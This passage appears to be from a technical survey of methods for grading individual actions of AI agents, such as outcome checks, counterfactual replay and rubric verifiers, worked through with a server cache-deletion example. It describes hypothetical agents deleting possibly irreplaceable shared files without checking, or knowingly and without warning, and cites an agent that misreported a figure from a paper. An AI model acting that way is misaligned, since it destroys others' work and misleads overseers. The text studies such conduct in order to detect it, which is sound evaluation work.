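A result is useful evidence when the grader doesn't know how risky the action was. Suppose the grader thinks it equally likely that directories like this one hold an only copy 1% of the time or 10% of the time. At 1% they would accept the deletion, and at 10% they would reject it. Then they learn that nothing was lost. By Bayes' rule, the probability that the risk was low is now

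P(low risk | nothing lost) = (0.5 × 0.99) / (0.5 × 0.99 + 0.5 × 0.90) = 0.52.

The good result has moved the grader from 50% to 52%. If the build had been lost, the calculation would be

P(low risk | build lost) = (0.5 × 0.01) / (0.5 × 0.01 + 0.5 × 0.10) = 0.09.

A loss is much stronger evidence because it is ten times as likely under the high risk as under the low one. An intact build is only 1.1 times as likely under the low risk as under the high one. Each further harmless deletion of a similar directory multiplies the odds by 1.1 again, so the grader would need 31 harmless deletions in a row, and no losses, to become 95% confident that the risk was low. (One could also simulate the result many times instead of waiting for more deletions.)

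A good result is stronger evidence of a good action when bad actions rarely produce it. If an agent enters a six-digit code and the door opens, the code was almost certainly right, because a random guess works once in a million tries. Passing thorough software tests is also strong evidence, since few wrong programs pass them. Careless deletions usually do no harm, so a harmless deletion is weak evidence that the agent was careful.

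### Checks after each step

Running a check after every step can connect results to single actions. *Prefix Executability* (Rezaeian, Sun and colleagues, 2026) does this without a reference path. A program replays the agent's tool calls in order and tests whether each one could run, without using a model judge. The tool must exist, the arguments must have the right form, any values the call refers to must be available, and the tool's stated preconditions must hold in the current state. A prefix, the first k calls of a run, is executable if every call in it passes.

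Their results show that a final check can miss many invalid calls. In one setup, an agent based on Llama 4 Maverick wrote a plan and followed it on 200 tasks. It completed 148 of them, but 138 of those runs included at least one invalid call. With GPT-5.4, two versions of the agent each succeeded on 94% of the same tasks. Every call was valid in 94% of one version's runs, but in only 47% of the runs by the version that did not check its plan before acting.

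An invalid call may be a minor mistake, though. Rezaeian and colleagues describe an agent that tries to delete a contact by giving a phone number where the tool needs an identifier. The tool rejects the call and nothing changes. The agent then looks up the identifier and deletes the right contact. The three calls score 0, 1 and 1 individually, but 0, 0 and 0 as prefixes, because every prefix includes the failed first call. Prefix scores measure how long a run went without an error. Grading a single action requires the individual scores, because prefix scoring penalizes the agent's sensible lookup for the earlier error.

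The cache deletion passes this method's check because the directory exists, the agent has permission to delete it, and the command is well formed. But as Rezaeian and colleagues say, a call that can be executed isn't necessarily correct or safe. Invalid calls are often the safer mistakes, because the system refuses to carry them out.

Step checks can test for more than whether a call runs. In *BizAgentBench* (2026), a benchmark of long business tasks, a run succeeds only if

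Success = G ∧ P ∧ F,

where G tests the requested result, P tests requirements on how the agent works, and F tests that it has left protected objects alone and caused no prohibited side effects. The symbol ∧ means "and". If a company must always keep a certain amount in reserve, for example, the program looks at the balance after each relevant change. An agent that drained the account and refilled it before the end would pass a check of the final balance and fail this one. Different sequences of actions can still pass.

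The same approach could work on the server. After each step, a script could test whether every file that existed at the start still exists somewhere, perhaps compressed or on another disk. It would flag the deletion immediately, whether or not the build was in the directory. But it would also flag an agent that emptied the trash, which is an acceptable way to free space. To prevent such false alarms, somebody would have to list the files that matter, and there may be nobody on a shared server who knows which ones do.

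### When the result is enough

An outcome check is enough on its own if the test is complete, the steps are reversible and the run has no side effects that the test misses. A complete test passes every result the user would accept and fails every other. *One Success Isn't Reliability* (2026), a benchmark of business workflows, comes closer to completeness than a simple comparison with the goal does. Its checks reject a duplicate ticket or an ineligible refund even if the agent also did what the customer asked. In 30 cases it adds a written criterion for something the database can't show, such as whether the agent disclosed a hotel's confidential classification.

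Reversibility matters because the test can miss harm that is no longer visible when it runs or that appears only afterwards. If every step can be undone, and someone would notice the need in time, a wrong step does little harm beyond the effort of undoing it. The third condition keeps any harm where the test can detect it. An email to a customer fails both conditions, since nobody can unsend it and the agent's own files don't show its effect.

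A coding agent that writes a sorting function in a disposable copy of a project, with thorough tests and no internet access, meets these conditions fairly well. If the function passes the tests, the individual edits hardly need grading, because any clumsy ones only wasted time.

The result is a poor basis for grading the agent's action on the shared server. The disk-space test doesn't check what the agent deleted, nobody can restore the build, and the disk holds other people's work. A full snapshot of the disk just before the run would make relying on the result considerably safer, because the owner of a lost build could get it back. It would also make the deletion easier to defend, provided the agent knew the snapshot existed.

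## Comparing the action with what would have happened otherwise

A grader can also use a snapshot of the server to try the other actions. For example, the grader can restore the snapshot, have the agent compress logs instead of deleting the cache, and compare the two results. Counterfactual grading scores an action by how much better or worse its result is than the baseline, which can combine several alternatives.

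Such a comparison needs a common unit, so suppose that everything on the server has a value in hours of work. The freed space is worth 10 hours to the user. Rebuilding the cache costs 2 hours, and losing the only copy of the unreleased build costs 40. Deleting the cache is then worth 8 hours in nine cases out of ten and −32 in the tenth, so its expected value is

0.9 × 8 + 0.1 × (−32) = 4.

In an invented example, compressing logs is worth only 9, because somebody will later spend an hour unpacking them. Asking a colleague first is worth only 7, because the user waits 3 hours. Doing nothing is worth 0. Any real comparison needs figures like these.

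### The advantage of an action

People who train agents by rewarding good results call this kind of score an advantage. Chen, Sun and colleagues (2026), in *The Trace Is the State*, define it in essence as

A(s, a) = E[R | s, a] − E[R | s].

R is the result of the run and E is the expected value. The first term is the expected result given the situation and the action. The second is the expected result given only the situation, so it averages over the actions the agent might take, weighted by how often it takes each. Suppose that in this situation the agent deletes the cache 50% of the time, compresses logs 30% and asks 20%. The second term is then 0.5 × 4 + 0.3 × 9 + 0.2 × 7 = 6.1, and the advantage of deleting the cache is 4 − 6.1 = −2.1 hours.

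Both terms include everything that happens after the action. Asking first is worth 7 only if the agent waits for the answer and acts on it. If it would delete the cache whatever the colleague said, asking would be worth 4 − 3 = 1. A sensible action can therefore get a poor score because of what the same agent tends to do next. A better agent could finish the run instead, but the score would then measure something else. In *From Reasoning to Agentic*, a survey of 69 papers on assigning credit to single steps, Zhang (2026) points out that each choice of reference action, continuation or final test defines a different quantity, although researchers call them all "credit".

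### The verdict depends on the baseline

| Baseline | Value of the baseline | Deleting the cache | Asking first | Compressing logs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Doing nothing | 0 | +4 | +7 | +9 |
| The agent's usual mix | 6.1 | −2.1 | +0.9 | +2.9 |
| Best available action | 9 | −5 | −2 | 0 |

Each baseline subtracts the same amount from every action, so a grader can use any baseline to rank the actions. But the choice matters when the grader has to accept or reject the deletion, because the first row leads to the opposite decision from the other two.

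Doing nothing is the right baseline for finding out whether the user is better off for having used the agent, but it is a lenient test of acceptability. The deletion passes, although the user could have had slightly more benefit with no risk to the build. Doing nothing also isn't always worth 0. If the server were about to crash and lose the user 30 hours, the deletion would score +34, even though the agent had been no more careful.

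Condition 2 in the definition of A*(s) uses the best available action as the baseline. With a margin δ of 2 hours, asking first passes and the deletion fails. If there were no margin, every action except the single best one would fail. However, it is difficult to know which action is best.

Trainers use the agent's usual mix of actions as the baseline because subtracting an amount that doesn't depend on the action leaves the average direction of training unchanged and can remove much of the noise. This baseline is odd for judging a single action, because it compares the agent with its own habits. If the agent deleted caches 90% of the time and otherwise did nothing, the baseline would be 3.6 and the same deletion would score +0.4. If it always deleted them, the deletion would score 0. The habits of a competent administrator would make a steadier standard, but nobody has measured them.

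None of these scores covers permission, so a grader still has to check that separately.

### Running the alternatives

When nobody knows the probabilities, a grader can estimate the advantage by experiment:

1. Restore the situation as it was just before the action.
2. Substitute an alternative action.
3. Let the agent continue to the end and record the result.
4. Do this several times for each alternative and for the original action, and average the results.
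5. Subtract the baseline's average from the original action's average.

Chen and colleagues do this with teams of language models that solve mathematics problems by messaging one another, treating each message as one action. They compare each message's result with the average result of the other messages sampled at the same point. They prove that this gives an unbiased estimate of the advantage, provided that the samples come from the agent's own policy and the experimenter can restore the situation in which the message was written.

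In *Counterfactual Rollout Replay*, Li, Wang and colleagues (2026) study agents that repair software, which is closer to the server. They save the state of the agent's sandbox, choose up to four steps in a run, try one alternative at each, and run software tests on the final program. Each result is 0 or 1, and a step's score is the actual result minus the alternative's, so it can only be −1, 0 or 1. These scores are usable in training, where the errors average out over thousands of runs, but they are far too crude for judging one action.

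Their sampler also never repeats the action the agent took, which changes the baseline. On the server, the agent's remaining choices would be compressing logs (60%) and asking (40%), worth 8.2 together, and the deletion would score −4.2 instead of −2.1. In general, if the agent takes an action with probability p and the alternatives come in their usual proportions,

advantage = (1 − p) × (score against the other actions).

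Leaving the action out of its own baseline doesn't change the sign of the difference, but it makes actions the agent often takes look more extreme, whether good or bad.

Sampling finds only alternatives that the sampler can generate, and the sampler is usually the agent itself. If the agent would move the cache to an empty disk 2% of the time, four samples have only an 8% chance of including that option. If the agent is certain of its action, sampling produces no alternatives. Li, Wang and colleagues skip the steps where the agent is nearly certain what to do, so their method doesn't grade its most confident mistakes. They also found that 12% of 20,000 logged alternatives were invalid when the agent tried them.

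Restoring the situation can be easy or impossible. In *The Replay Gap*, Gonuguntla (2026) rebuilt coding runs by rerunning the recorded commands in a fresh container, and 99.99% of 11,702 commands ended with the same return code. Restoring the situation is harder when a colleague has already answered a question. Chen and colleagues' proof applies only if the record contains everything that affects what follows, or if the experimenter redraws the missing parts at random from the right distribution.

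A snapshot of the server restores the cache directory with whatever was in it. If the directory held the only copy of the build, every rerun of the deletion loses the build and is worth −32. Otherwise, every rerun is worth 8. Either way, the result reflects the agent's luck, and the reruns never average 4, the deletion's value given what the agent could have known. To measure that value, each run must start from a different server, drawn from those that would have looked the same to the agent.

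Attaching the rest of a logged run to a substituted action, instead of rerunning from that point, can give the wrong result. Gonuguntla tested this shortcut by letting a second model take over coding runs partway. When it took over early, only 3% to 8% of the later steps in the original log matched what happened. Swapping the model is a larger change than swapping one action, so these figures are probably too low for a single substitution. But even when the same model continued its own run from the early point, 27% of the steps matched for one model and 74% for the other. Gonuguntla also predicted the result of each takeover from the second model's own logged run on the same task. The prediction was wrong in all five cases where either the predicted or the actual result was a success.

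### How many runs it takes

The deletion is worth either 8 or −32 hours, which are 40 apart, so its standard deviation is 40 × √(0.1 × 0.9) = 12 hours. The average of n runs has a standard error of 12/√n, so it takes 144 runs to reduce the error to 1 hour. Ten runs are almost useless. There is a 35% chance that none of them loses a build, in which case the deletion scores 8 and appears better than asking first, and a 26% chance that at least two do, in which case it scores 0 or less.

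How many runs a verdict needs depends on the baseline. If the values of the other actions are known, about 23 runs make the 5-hour gap between deleting the cache and compressing logs twice as large as its standard error. The 2.1-hour gap to the agent's usual mix needs about 130. (On a real server it would be cheaper to look inside 144 caches than to run an agent 144 times.)

The values of the alternatives usually need measuring too. Chen and colleagues derive the noise for n alternatives with c runs each, when all of them have the same standard deviation σ:

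variance of the score = σ²/c + σ²/((n − 1)c) = σ²n / (c(n − 1)).

The first part of this value comes from the action's own average, and the second comes from the average of the alternatives. In the experiments, the observed noise was between 0.90 and 1.07 times this value. The experiments typically used four alternatives with four runs each. With those numbers, if every action on the server were as risky as the deletion, the standard error would be 6.9 hours, which is larger than any of the deletion's scores in the table. Mathematics answers are either right or wrong, so the standard deviation of their scores is never above half a point. Actions that cause great damage on rare occasions are much harder to measure this way.

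Even many runs may not show whether an action made a difference. In *Credit Without Ground Truth*, Zhang (2026) took 172 decision points from simulated household tasks and ran the original action and four alternatives 16 times each. Zhang then repeated this with new random numbers, for 27,520 runs in total. The two sets of scores correlated at 0.74, but their rankings of the decision points correlated at only 0.33. One would expect this if a few decisions matter a lot and most hardly matter, since the order of those that hardly matter is then mostly chance. Only 3 of the 172 scores were clearly different from zero.

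Comparing with the best alternative also adds a bias. The highest of several noisy averages is probably too high, which makes the original action look worse than it is. Zhang's procedure avoids this by using one set of runs to choose the best alternative and the other to measure it. In 30 failed runs, the chosen alternatives still succeeded 8.5 percentage points more often than repeating the original action.

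Replay can take a lot of computing even with one alternative per step. In the software experiment, it took 133 of 321 GPU-hours. The extra computing was worthwhile there because the agent trained with replay solved 41.7% of the tasks in SWE-bench Verified, against 36.7% for an agent trained for the same time on final results alone. In smaller tests, the gain disappeared once saving, restoring and rerunning took somewhere between two and four times as much computing.

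### Shared luck

Some of the noise is unrelated to the action. Suppose the server has an even chance of failing later in the day, whatever the agent did, and a failure causes a loss of 20 hours. This adds 100 to the variance of each branch. If a grader runs the deletion and the log compression independently, the difference between them has a variance of 144 + 100 + 100 = 344, and reducing the standard error to 1 hour takes 344 pairs of runs. If the failure occurs in both branches of a pair or in neither, it cancels out, and 144 pairs are enough.

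In *Same Luck, Different Choice*, Surio, Engel and colleagues (2026) apply this idea to the randomness inside the agent and call the method twin-world credit assignment. A language model picks each word, or piece of a word, at random according to its probabilities. One way to sample exactly from those probabilities is to add a suitable random number to each candidate's score and pick the highest. After the substituted action, their program uses the same random numbers in the alternative branch as in the original run. It indexes the numbers by turn, line and position, so the branches stay aligned even if a message is longer in one of them. If the substitution hardly matters, both branches usually produce the same text and therefore the same outcome, whereas branches with independent random numbers might differ by chance.

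Sharing doesn't change the expected score, and it reduces the variance according to

variance with shared luck = (1 − ρ) × variance with independent luck,

where ρ measures how closely the two results move together. Surio and colleagues tested the method on agents that answer questions by searching a fixed copy of Wikipedia. They needed something close to the true advantage for comparison, so they ran 128 extra runs for each of 1,036 decisions. Among decisions that made a noticeable difference, independent branches gave the wrong sign in 21.7% of cases and shared luck in 6.9%. The average ρ was 0.57, so the same precision takes 43% as many pairs. Agents trained with shared luck answered 42.7% of questions correctly on average, against 40.3% with independent branches.

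Sharing needs tools that give the same answer to the same request. When the researchers replaced retrieved passages at random with probability 0.3, ρ fell to 0.36. Sharing also doesn't make the agent's alternatives more varied. As training made the agent more decisive, the proportion of sampled alternatives that were identical to the original action rose from 5.2% to 29.4%. On the server, sharing removes the unrelated failure from the comparison but leaves the deletion's own variance of 144, because compressing logs can't lose the build.

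### Shared runs

Runs that test different actions can also share computation. *ASCT* (Li, Yang and colleagues, 2026) arranges the alternatives in a tree, where each node is a partly finished run and each branch is an action. The agent answers questions from documents and picks each action from a short menu, such as one of five retrieval programs, or stopping versus searching again. The method allows 12 runs per decision. It tries every action at least once, then uses a search rule to allocate the remaining runs. When several runs begin with the same steps, it carries those steps out once and stores the result.

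A complete menu removes the problem of unimagined alternatives, at least for actions on the menu. The grader can then calculate the baseline directly by weighting each action's estimated value by the agent's probability of taking it, as in the sum that gave 6.1 for the server.

The agent trained with the tree method scored 0.619 on a measure that combines answer quality with cost. An agent trained with VinePPO, which uses fresh runs to estimate the value of the situation before and after each action, scored 0.594. The tree method used 50.3% fewer tokens (the units of text that a model processes) for its extra runs, mainly because it uses a search rule to choose later actions. VinePPO asks the agent's model to choose them, which took 251 million of its 388 million tokens. The tree itself isn't the main reason for the saving, since VinePPO could also reuse stored steps. The tree method used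 more tokens than VinePPO to carry out the steps, 193 million against 137 million. Because a search rule chooses the later actions, the tree method's values describe what happens when that rule finishes the run, which may differ from what the agent would have done.

In a small check on two questions, Li, Yang and colleagues repeated the estimates to see whether their signs, and therefore the verdicts, stayed the same. With 12 runs per decision and the simplest search rule, the signs agreed 80% of the time, compared with 63% for runs sampled without a tree.

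### Leaving an action out

A seemingly simpler experiment removes the action without replacing it. The study that found four unnecessary searches in a household task used this method, and other researchers grade a team of agents by deleting one member's message and seeing how the rest perform. Chen and colleagues show that deleting a message differs from replacing it because deletion leaves the other agents with input they would rarely receive in normal work. The score therefore reflects the value of having any message at that point, as well as the value of this particular one.

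The error is the same for every message the agent could have sent at a given decision point, so it doesn't affect how those messages rank. It does shift their scores relative to zero, by an amount that differs between decision points. In the server example, removing the deletion amounts to using inaction as the baseline. Every action then scores 6.1 hours higher than it does against the agent's usual mix of actions, so the deletion's score rises from −2.1 to +4. More runs would measure the +4 more precisely but wouldn't reduce the error.

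Chen and colleagues measured how much a team's success rate shifted when they removed its plan, using 150 mathematics questions and a team in which one model plans, a second solves and a third checks. On the 52 questions where the choice of plan mattered most, the shift averaged 0.02 on a scale from 0 to 1, but its average size regardless of direction was 0.20. Some of the 0.20 is sampling noise, since each shift was estimated from few runs. Even so, someone grading one action can't assume from the near-zero average that the action had little effect.

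### When nothing can be replayed

Often the alternative can't be tried afterwards, because the server's state has changed or the action was sending an email, and only the log is left. Logs contain only the actions that agents took, and comparing the runs in which an agent deleted a cache with those in which it compressed logs can be badly misleading. Zhang's survey includes a proof that such logs may not even show which action is better. Suppose the agent can see a status light that the log doesn't record, and the light is green on half of all days. The agent deletes the cache on green days and compresses logs on red ones, and every run succeeds. Two different situations would produce these same logs. In the first, deleting would have worked every day and compressing would have failed on green days, so deleting is better by 50 percentage points. In the second, compressing would have worked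 every day and deleting would have failed on red days, so deleting is worse by 50 points.

Instead of running each alternative, a model can be trained to predict the result from the situation and the action. Chen and colleagues trained a small one on 400 decision points with 16 runs each and tested it on 100 others. Its ranking of the four alternatives correlated at 0.29 with a careful measurement, compared with 0.69 for a ranking based on four actual runs per alternative. Four times as much training data didn't close the gap, though a larger model might have done better.

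A model judge can also score each step directly. In Zhang's household tasks, the scores from a 72-billion-parameter judge had a median rank correlation of 0.11 with replay. The correlation was low partly because replay used only three runs per action, which made its scores imprecise. With 16 runs per action, the median was 0.78, but Zhang could compute the correlation for only 13 of 43 trajectories, and the confidence interval extended to zero.

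Li, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Choosing Before Acting*, combine several substitutes in what they call comparative value estimation. Their model estimates the probability that a task will succeed if the agent makes a particular tool call. It learns from pairs of calls in similar situations, which come from three sources:

- **Logs.** The researchers group runs with similar histories and compare the success rates of different next calls. Hidden differences like the status light can distort these.
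- **A simulator.** It executes nothing. It gives every tool a probability of success and every transition between tools a reliability, and multiplies them along a path.
- **Imagined continuations.** A language model describes what would follow each call and judges whether the task would succeed.

Agents guided by these estimates did better on three benchmarks of tool use. When used for grading, however, the simulator can penalise precautions, because every further step multiplies the value by numbers below 1. A longer path therefore scores lower unless its steps are more reliable. If all the probabilities are 0.95, deleting the cache scores 0.95, while looking inside first and then deleting it scores 0.95³, or 0.86.

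Li, Zhang and colleagues also report that at 49% of the decision points they examined, the tool the agent preferred had a lower success rate than an alternative. Between two equally good tools, chance alone would produce such a reversal about half of the time, so the figure need not mean that the agent chose badly. It does suggest that an agent's own preference is weak evidence that its action was the best one.

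The accuracy of imagined continuations depends on how well a model predicts the environment. *Bridging the Agent-World Gap* (2026), a survey of models that predict in text how an environment will respond, warns that a grader who relies on a wrong prediction of the environment's state may reject a correct action. It also cites evidence that simulated users are too cooperative, which makes agents look more capable than they are. In the server example, an imagined colleague would probably answer at once and know exactly what was in the cache, so asking first would look better than it is.

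Rough estimates are sometimes good enough. If the probability of losing the build is p, deleting the cache is worth 8 − 40p hours. The deletion passes against doing nothing if p is below 20%, but passes against compressing logs, with a margin of 2 hours, only if p is at most 2.5%. A grader who knows only that p is between 5% and 15% will therefore accept the deletion under the first baseline and reject it under the second, just as a grader who knows that p is 10% would.

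## Scoring the action against written criteria

A grader can also reject the cache deletion because the agent never looked inside the directory, without estimating p. A rubric scores several such criteria separately, and any action that meets them can pass, even one that nobody thought of. But someone has to know the right criteria and decide how much each one matters.

A rubric for the server might look like this, with invented points:

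| Criterion | Points available | Deleting the cache |
|---|---|---|
| Frees the space | 4 | 4 |
| Stays on the task | 2 | 2 |
| Checks the contents first | 3 | 0 |
| Keeps a way to undo the step | 3 | 0 |
| If the directory turns out to hold irreplaceable files, warns their owner | 3 | Excluded |

The last criterion is conditional, so it counts only if its condition holds. The agent never listed the directory, so nothing in the trajectory shows that the condition holds, and the grader leaves the criterion out. The score is

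r = points earned / points available = (4 + 2 + 0 + 0) / (4 + 2 + 3 + 3) = 6/12 = 0.5,

where both sums cover only the criteria that apply. With a pass mark of 0.8, the deletion fails.

### How the Universal Verifier works

The formula and the pass mark come from the Universal Verifier, a program that Rosset and colleagues built at Microsoft to judge agents that use websites. It calls a language model many times, in roughly this order:

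1. The model writes the criteria from the task alone, without seeing what the agent did, and checks whether any of them depend on each other.
2. It scores the run using only the written record of the agent's actions.
3. It rates every screenshot for relevance to every criterion, and the program keeps the most relevant ones for each.
4. It describes the evidence in these screenshots and uses it to decide which conditional criteria apply.
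5. It looks for assumptions in the rubric that the screenshots contradict.
6. It scores every criterion again, and this time the screenshots override the agent's own account.
7. It searches the run for side effects that the user didn't request and the rubric didn't anticipate, and deducts points for them.
8. It decides separately whether the user got what they wanted.

One run with 47 screenshots and three criteria took 65 calls. Many of those calls were used to find evidence, because a model that sees dozens of screenshots at once can easily miss the decisive one. Scoring twice helps expose invented claims. In one run, an agent reported that an image-captioning model improved a standard score by 6.2%, although the abstract it had opened gave 2.8%.

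The process score, which is complete after step 7, can differ from the outcome verdict in step 8. An agent that finds the right product but is stopped by a login wall keeps its process points, although the user gets nothing. An agent that causes a side effect nearly always fails the outcome but loses only part of its process score. For example, one user asked an agent to compare shipping options for a sensor, and the agent also put the sensor in a shopping cart.

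The process score is more useful than the outcome verdict for grading a single action because it depends less on luck. The cache deletion gets 0.5 whether or not the directory held the unreleased build. The outcome verdict would probably be a success, since the trajectory shows 25 GB of new free space and no sign of a loss.

### Faults in the rubric

Rosset and colleagues estimate informally that better rubrics produced about half of the verifier's gains in agreement with people. Models that write rubrics often add requirements that the user didn't ask for. One task was to find a live music event in Nashville and then songs by its performers on Spotify, but an early rubric also gave points for ticket prices, a link to the event and links to the songs. The agent failed with 5 of 9 points, but without those three criteria it got 5 of 6 and passed.

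On the server, an invented 3-point criterion, such as reporting the size of every directory, would lower the score of the deletion, which fails either way, from 6/12 to 6/15, or 0.4. But the same criterion would lower an otherwise perfect action to 12/15, exactly the pass mark, and with one more invented point, it would fail.

Removing invented requirements accounts for only part of the improvement in the published examples. On a hotel task, the score rose from 2/8 to 9/9 under the new rubric. Removing the two invented criteria alone would have raised it only to 2/4, still a failure. The rest of the rise came from a reversed judgment about whether the agent had found the cheapest suitable hotel.

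A rubric can also deduct points for the same error several times. An agent had to find the person with the longest surname among the members of two boy bands and report his net worth, but it chose Timberlake instead of Kirkpatrick. The Universal Verifier deducts points for the wrong name but not for looking up Timberlake's net worth, because it judges each criterion by the information the agent had at that step. This rule should be applied cautiously when that information comes from the agent's carelessness. If the agent on the server had concluded from the directory's name that it held nothing of value, the deletion would be consistent with that belief, even though the agent could have known better.

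The server rubric has a related fault. Suppose an agent lists the directory, finds only build artifacts, and deletes it. The agent gets 9 of 12 points, or 0.75, and fails for not keeping a copy of worthless files. The criterion about undoing the step should apply only when the directory might contain something worth keeping. The agent would then get 9 of 9.

Early versions of the verifier wrote and scored the rubric in a single call. The model tended to write criteria that the agent had already met. A model that has just seen the cache deletion might give points for choosing a large directory and typing a valid command. Having the model write the criteria before it sees the trajectory prevents this.

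Criteria can also test the wrong thing. If the question is how many people work remotely, a rubric that gives points for the number of remote job postings will pass a wrong answer. Rosset and colleagues had an AI agent search for improvements to the verifier, and one of its successful changes was a rule that each criterion must test the exact quantity in the task.

Conditional criteria prevent some unfair deductions. One user wanted the price of a window seat on a direct flight, or a statement that no such flight existed. Such flights existed, and the agent earned only 1 of the 4 points for reporting the price, so it scored 10/13. If there had been no such flights, those 4 points would not have counted and the agent would have scored 9/9.

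But leaving criteria out can also reward an agent for not looking. Suppose another agent lists the cache directory, sees the only copy of the unreleased build, and deletes it without warning anyone. The conditional criterion now applies, so this agent gets 9 of 15 points, or 0.6. Both agents fail, but the one that knowingly destroyed a colleague's work scores higher than the one that never looked, which got 0.5.

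### The weights decide the verdict

This ranking is possible because points for one criterion can make up for a failure on another. With 6 points for freeing the space and staying on the task, the deletion passes if

6 / (6 + x) ≥ 0.8,

where x is the number of points for checking the contents and keeping a way to undo the step. It passes when x is 1.5 or less. An author who considers these two criteria minor details could give them 1 point and half a point, and the same rubric would approve the deletion. The facts and the wording would be identical (and rewording a criterion can change verdicts as well).

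*ADARUBRIC* (Ding, 2026) gives a similar example on a scale from 1 to 5. A run scores 5 for searching, 5 for extracting information and 1 for reasoning. If reasoning has 30% of the weight, the weighted average is 3.8, which is above the pass mark of 3.5. Ding therefore sets a minimum score for each criterion, such as 3 for reasoning. On WebArena tasks, adding minimums raised the correlation with experts' rankings from 0.75 to 0.79.

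If the overall score is the lowest criterion score, the cache deletion fails however small the weights are, because it scores 0 on two criteria. The disadvantage is that a low score on any one criterion can fail an action, even if the model invented that criterion. Taking the minimum therefore makes sense only for criteria that a person has checked. A weighted average limits the effect of a bad criterion, although it is more likely to pass a bad action.

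### How often the verdicts agree with people

Rosset and colleagues compared the Universal Verifier with two older model judges that don't use rubrics. WebVoyager's judge receives the screenshots and the agent's final answer. WebJudge identifies the task's key points, then receives the most relevant screenshots and the full list of actions. The team labeled 140 runs by Fara-7B, a small web agent, and outside annotators labeled another 106. The table shows the results for outcomes.

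| Judge and model | False acceptance, 140 runs | False rejection, 140 runs | Kappa, 140 runs | False acceptance, 106 runs | False rejection, 106 runs | Kappa, 106 runs |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| WebVoyager, GPT-4o | 45% | 24% | 0.31 | 60% | 12% | 0.13 |
| WebJudge, o4-mini | 22% | 33% | 0.44 | 40% | 12% | 0.26 |
| Universal Verifier, GPT-5.2 | 1% | 32% | 0.64 | 8% | 31% | 0.58 |

The Universal Verifier accepts few failed runs, but it rejects nearly a third of the successful ones. The published rates are consistent with 81 successes in the first set and only 17 in the second, so it wrongly rejected about 26 and 5 of them. During development, it marked some runs as failed for trivial reasons, such as one in which no screenshot supported the agent's inference that most Coursera courses can be audited for free. Its designer added a rule to separate minor faults from critical ones, which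 helped.

On process, its kappa was 0.59 for the first set and 0.43 for the second, with false acceptance rates of 4% and 20%. Judging how well an agent worked is evidently harder than judging whether it succeeded, and grading a single action is more like the former.

Both sets probably make the verifier look better than it is. The designer tuned it on the 140 runs over 32 rounds of changes. The labels for the 106 runs come from people who had already seen the verifier's verdicts. The verifier had a kappa of 0.39 and a false rejection rate of 62% when measured against the labels the same people gave before seeing its verdicts.

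The Universal Verifier also used a newer model than the older judges did. Rosset and colleagues tested those judges with GPT-5.2 and the Universal Verifier with older models, which allows a fairer comparison on the 140 runs. Each cell gives the false acceptance rate, the false rejection rate and kappa.

| Model | Older judge | Universal Verifier |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | WebVoyager: 45%, 24%, 0.31 | 36%, 12%, 0.53 |
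| o4-mini | WebJudge: 22%, 33%, 0.44 | 15%, 25%, 0.59 |
| GPT-5.2 | WebVoyager: 10%, 44%, 0.43 | 0%, 28%, 0.68 |
| GPT-5.2 | WebJudge: 7%, 57%, 0.33 | 0%, 28%, 0.68 |

(The kappa of 0.68 comes from a separate run. Repeated runs with identical instructions gave values from 0.64 to 0.71.)

When the judges use the same model, the Universal Verifier's design lowers both error rates in every row, so it does more than make the judge stricter. Rosset and colleagues conclude that its advantage comes from the design, not the model. That holds for its advantage over the older judges, but the near-zero false acceptance rate also depends on the model. With GPT-4o, the same design accepts more than a third of the failed runs.

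Scores depend on the judge model even when the criteria are identical. In another test, GPT-5.2 wrote all the rubrics and different models applied them. When grading process, GPT-4o accepted 32% of the badly executed runs and GPT-5.2 accepted 3%, while their false rejection rates were close, at 20% and 23%. Even on a yes-or-no criterion such as "Checks the contents first", a weak judge may accept the agent's claim without verifying it.

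Rosset and colleagues then used the verifier to rescore 2,957 runs from three web benchmarks. The table gives success rates.

| Benchmark and agent | Benchmark's own judge | Universal Verifier, process | Universal Verifier, outcome |
|---|---|---|---|
| WebVoyager, Fara-7B | 74.6% | 49.0% | 37.9% |
| WebVoyager, GPT-5 | 90.6% | 79.4% | 71.0% |
| Online-Mind2Web, Fara-7B | 32.2% | 25.8% | 15.8% |
| Online-Mind2Web, GPT-5 | 62.0% | 64.9% | 48.6% |
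| WebTailBench, Fara-7B | 39.6% | 39.6% | 23.2% |
| WebTailBench, GPT-5 | 62.5% | 63.5% | 39.9% |

The outcome figures are probably too low, because the verifier rejects so many good runs. If its error rates on the 140 runs also held for Fara-7B on WebVoyager, the true success rate x would satisfy

0.68x + 0.01(1 − x) = 0.379,

which gives 55%. That is far below the benchmark's 74.6%, but also far above 37.9%. Equal totals can be misleading as well. On WebTailBench, Fara-7B's process score matches the benchmark's figure exactly, yet the two judges disagreed about 24% of the individual runs.

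### Criteria for a single step

Grading one action requires criteria written for that action, because a sensible first step can fail a rubric written for the whole task. For example, listing the cache directory frees no space, so it loses 4 of the 12 points. It earns the other 8 for staying on task, checking the contents and doing no harm. The step fails with a score of 0.67, even though it is what the agent should have done.

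In *ARCO*, Tian, Zhang and colleagues (2026) train a model to write such criteria for agents that answer questions by searching a set of documents. At each step, the agent either searches or gives its final answer. The model writes three criteria for that action and scores each from −1 to 1, and the average is the step's score. A criterion might be whether a search query targets the right person, or whether the documents support the final answer.

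Tian and colleagues tested whether the criteria concern the action by giving another model the rubric and four actions from the same run, but not the question, and having it guess which action the rubric was for. It was right in 42% to 55% of cases, depending on the data and the model that wrote the rubrics, compared with 25% by chance. In one failure, the rubric mentioned "the missing person's birth date", which fitted both the correct action, a search for the astronaut Hans Schlegel's birth date, and a search for the birth date of another astronaut, Bertalan Farkas.

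Tian and colleagues want rubrics to be more specific so that this test becomes easier to pass. That may be right for training, but a very high score would be worrying when grading an action whose alternatives are unknown. A rubric that fits only one action is effectively a reference action, whereas "checks the contents first" is useful in the server example because many different actions satisfy it. The model also sees the action before it writes the criteria, an order that produced lenient criteria in early versions of the Universal Verifier.

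The scores also depend partly on luck. In training, the step scores of a run have to add up to 1 if the final answer is correct and to 0 if it is wrong, so a sound search can lose credit because of a later mistake. Most of the information ended up in the last step's score. A final answer from a correct run scores higher than one from a wrong run 82% to 87% of the time. For searches the figure is 58% to 65%, where 50% is chance. Some of that gap is expected, because a good search can precede a wrong answer, but these results give little evidence that the scores separate good searches from bad ones.

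Writing more criteria didn't help. With nine per step, the model still covered only about three themes, repeating them in different words. Each repetition gives its theme unintended extra weight.

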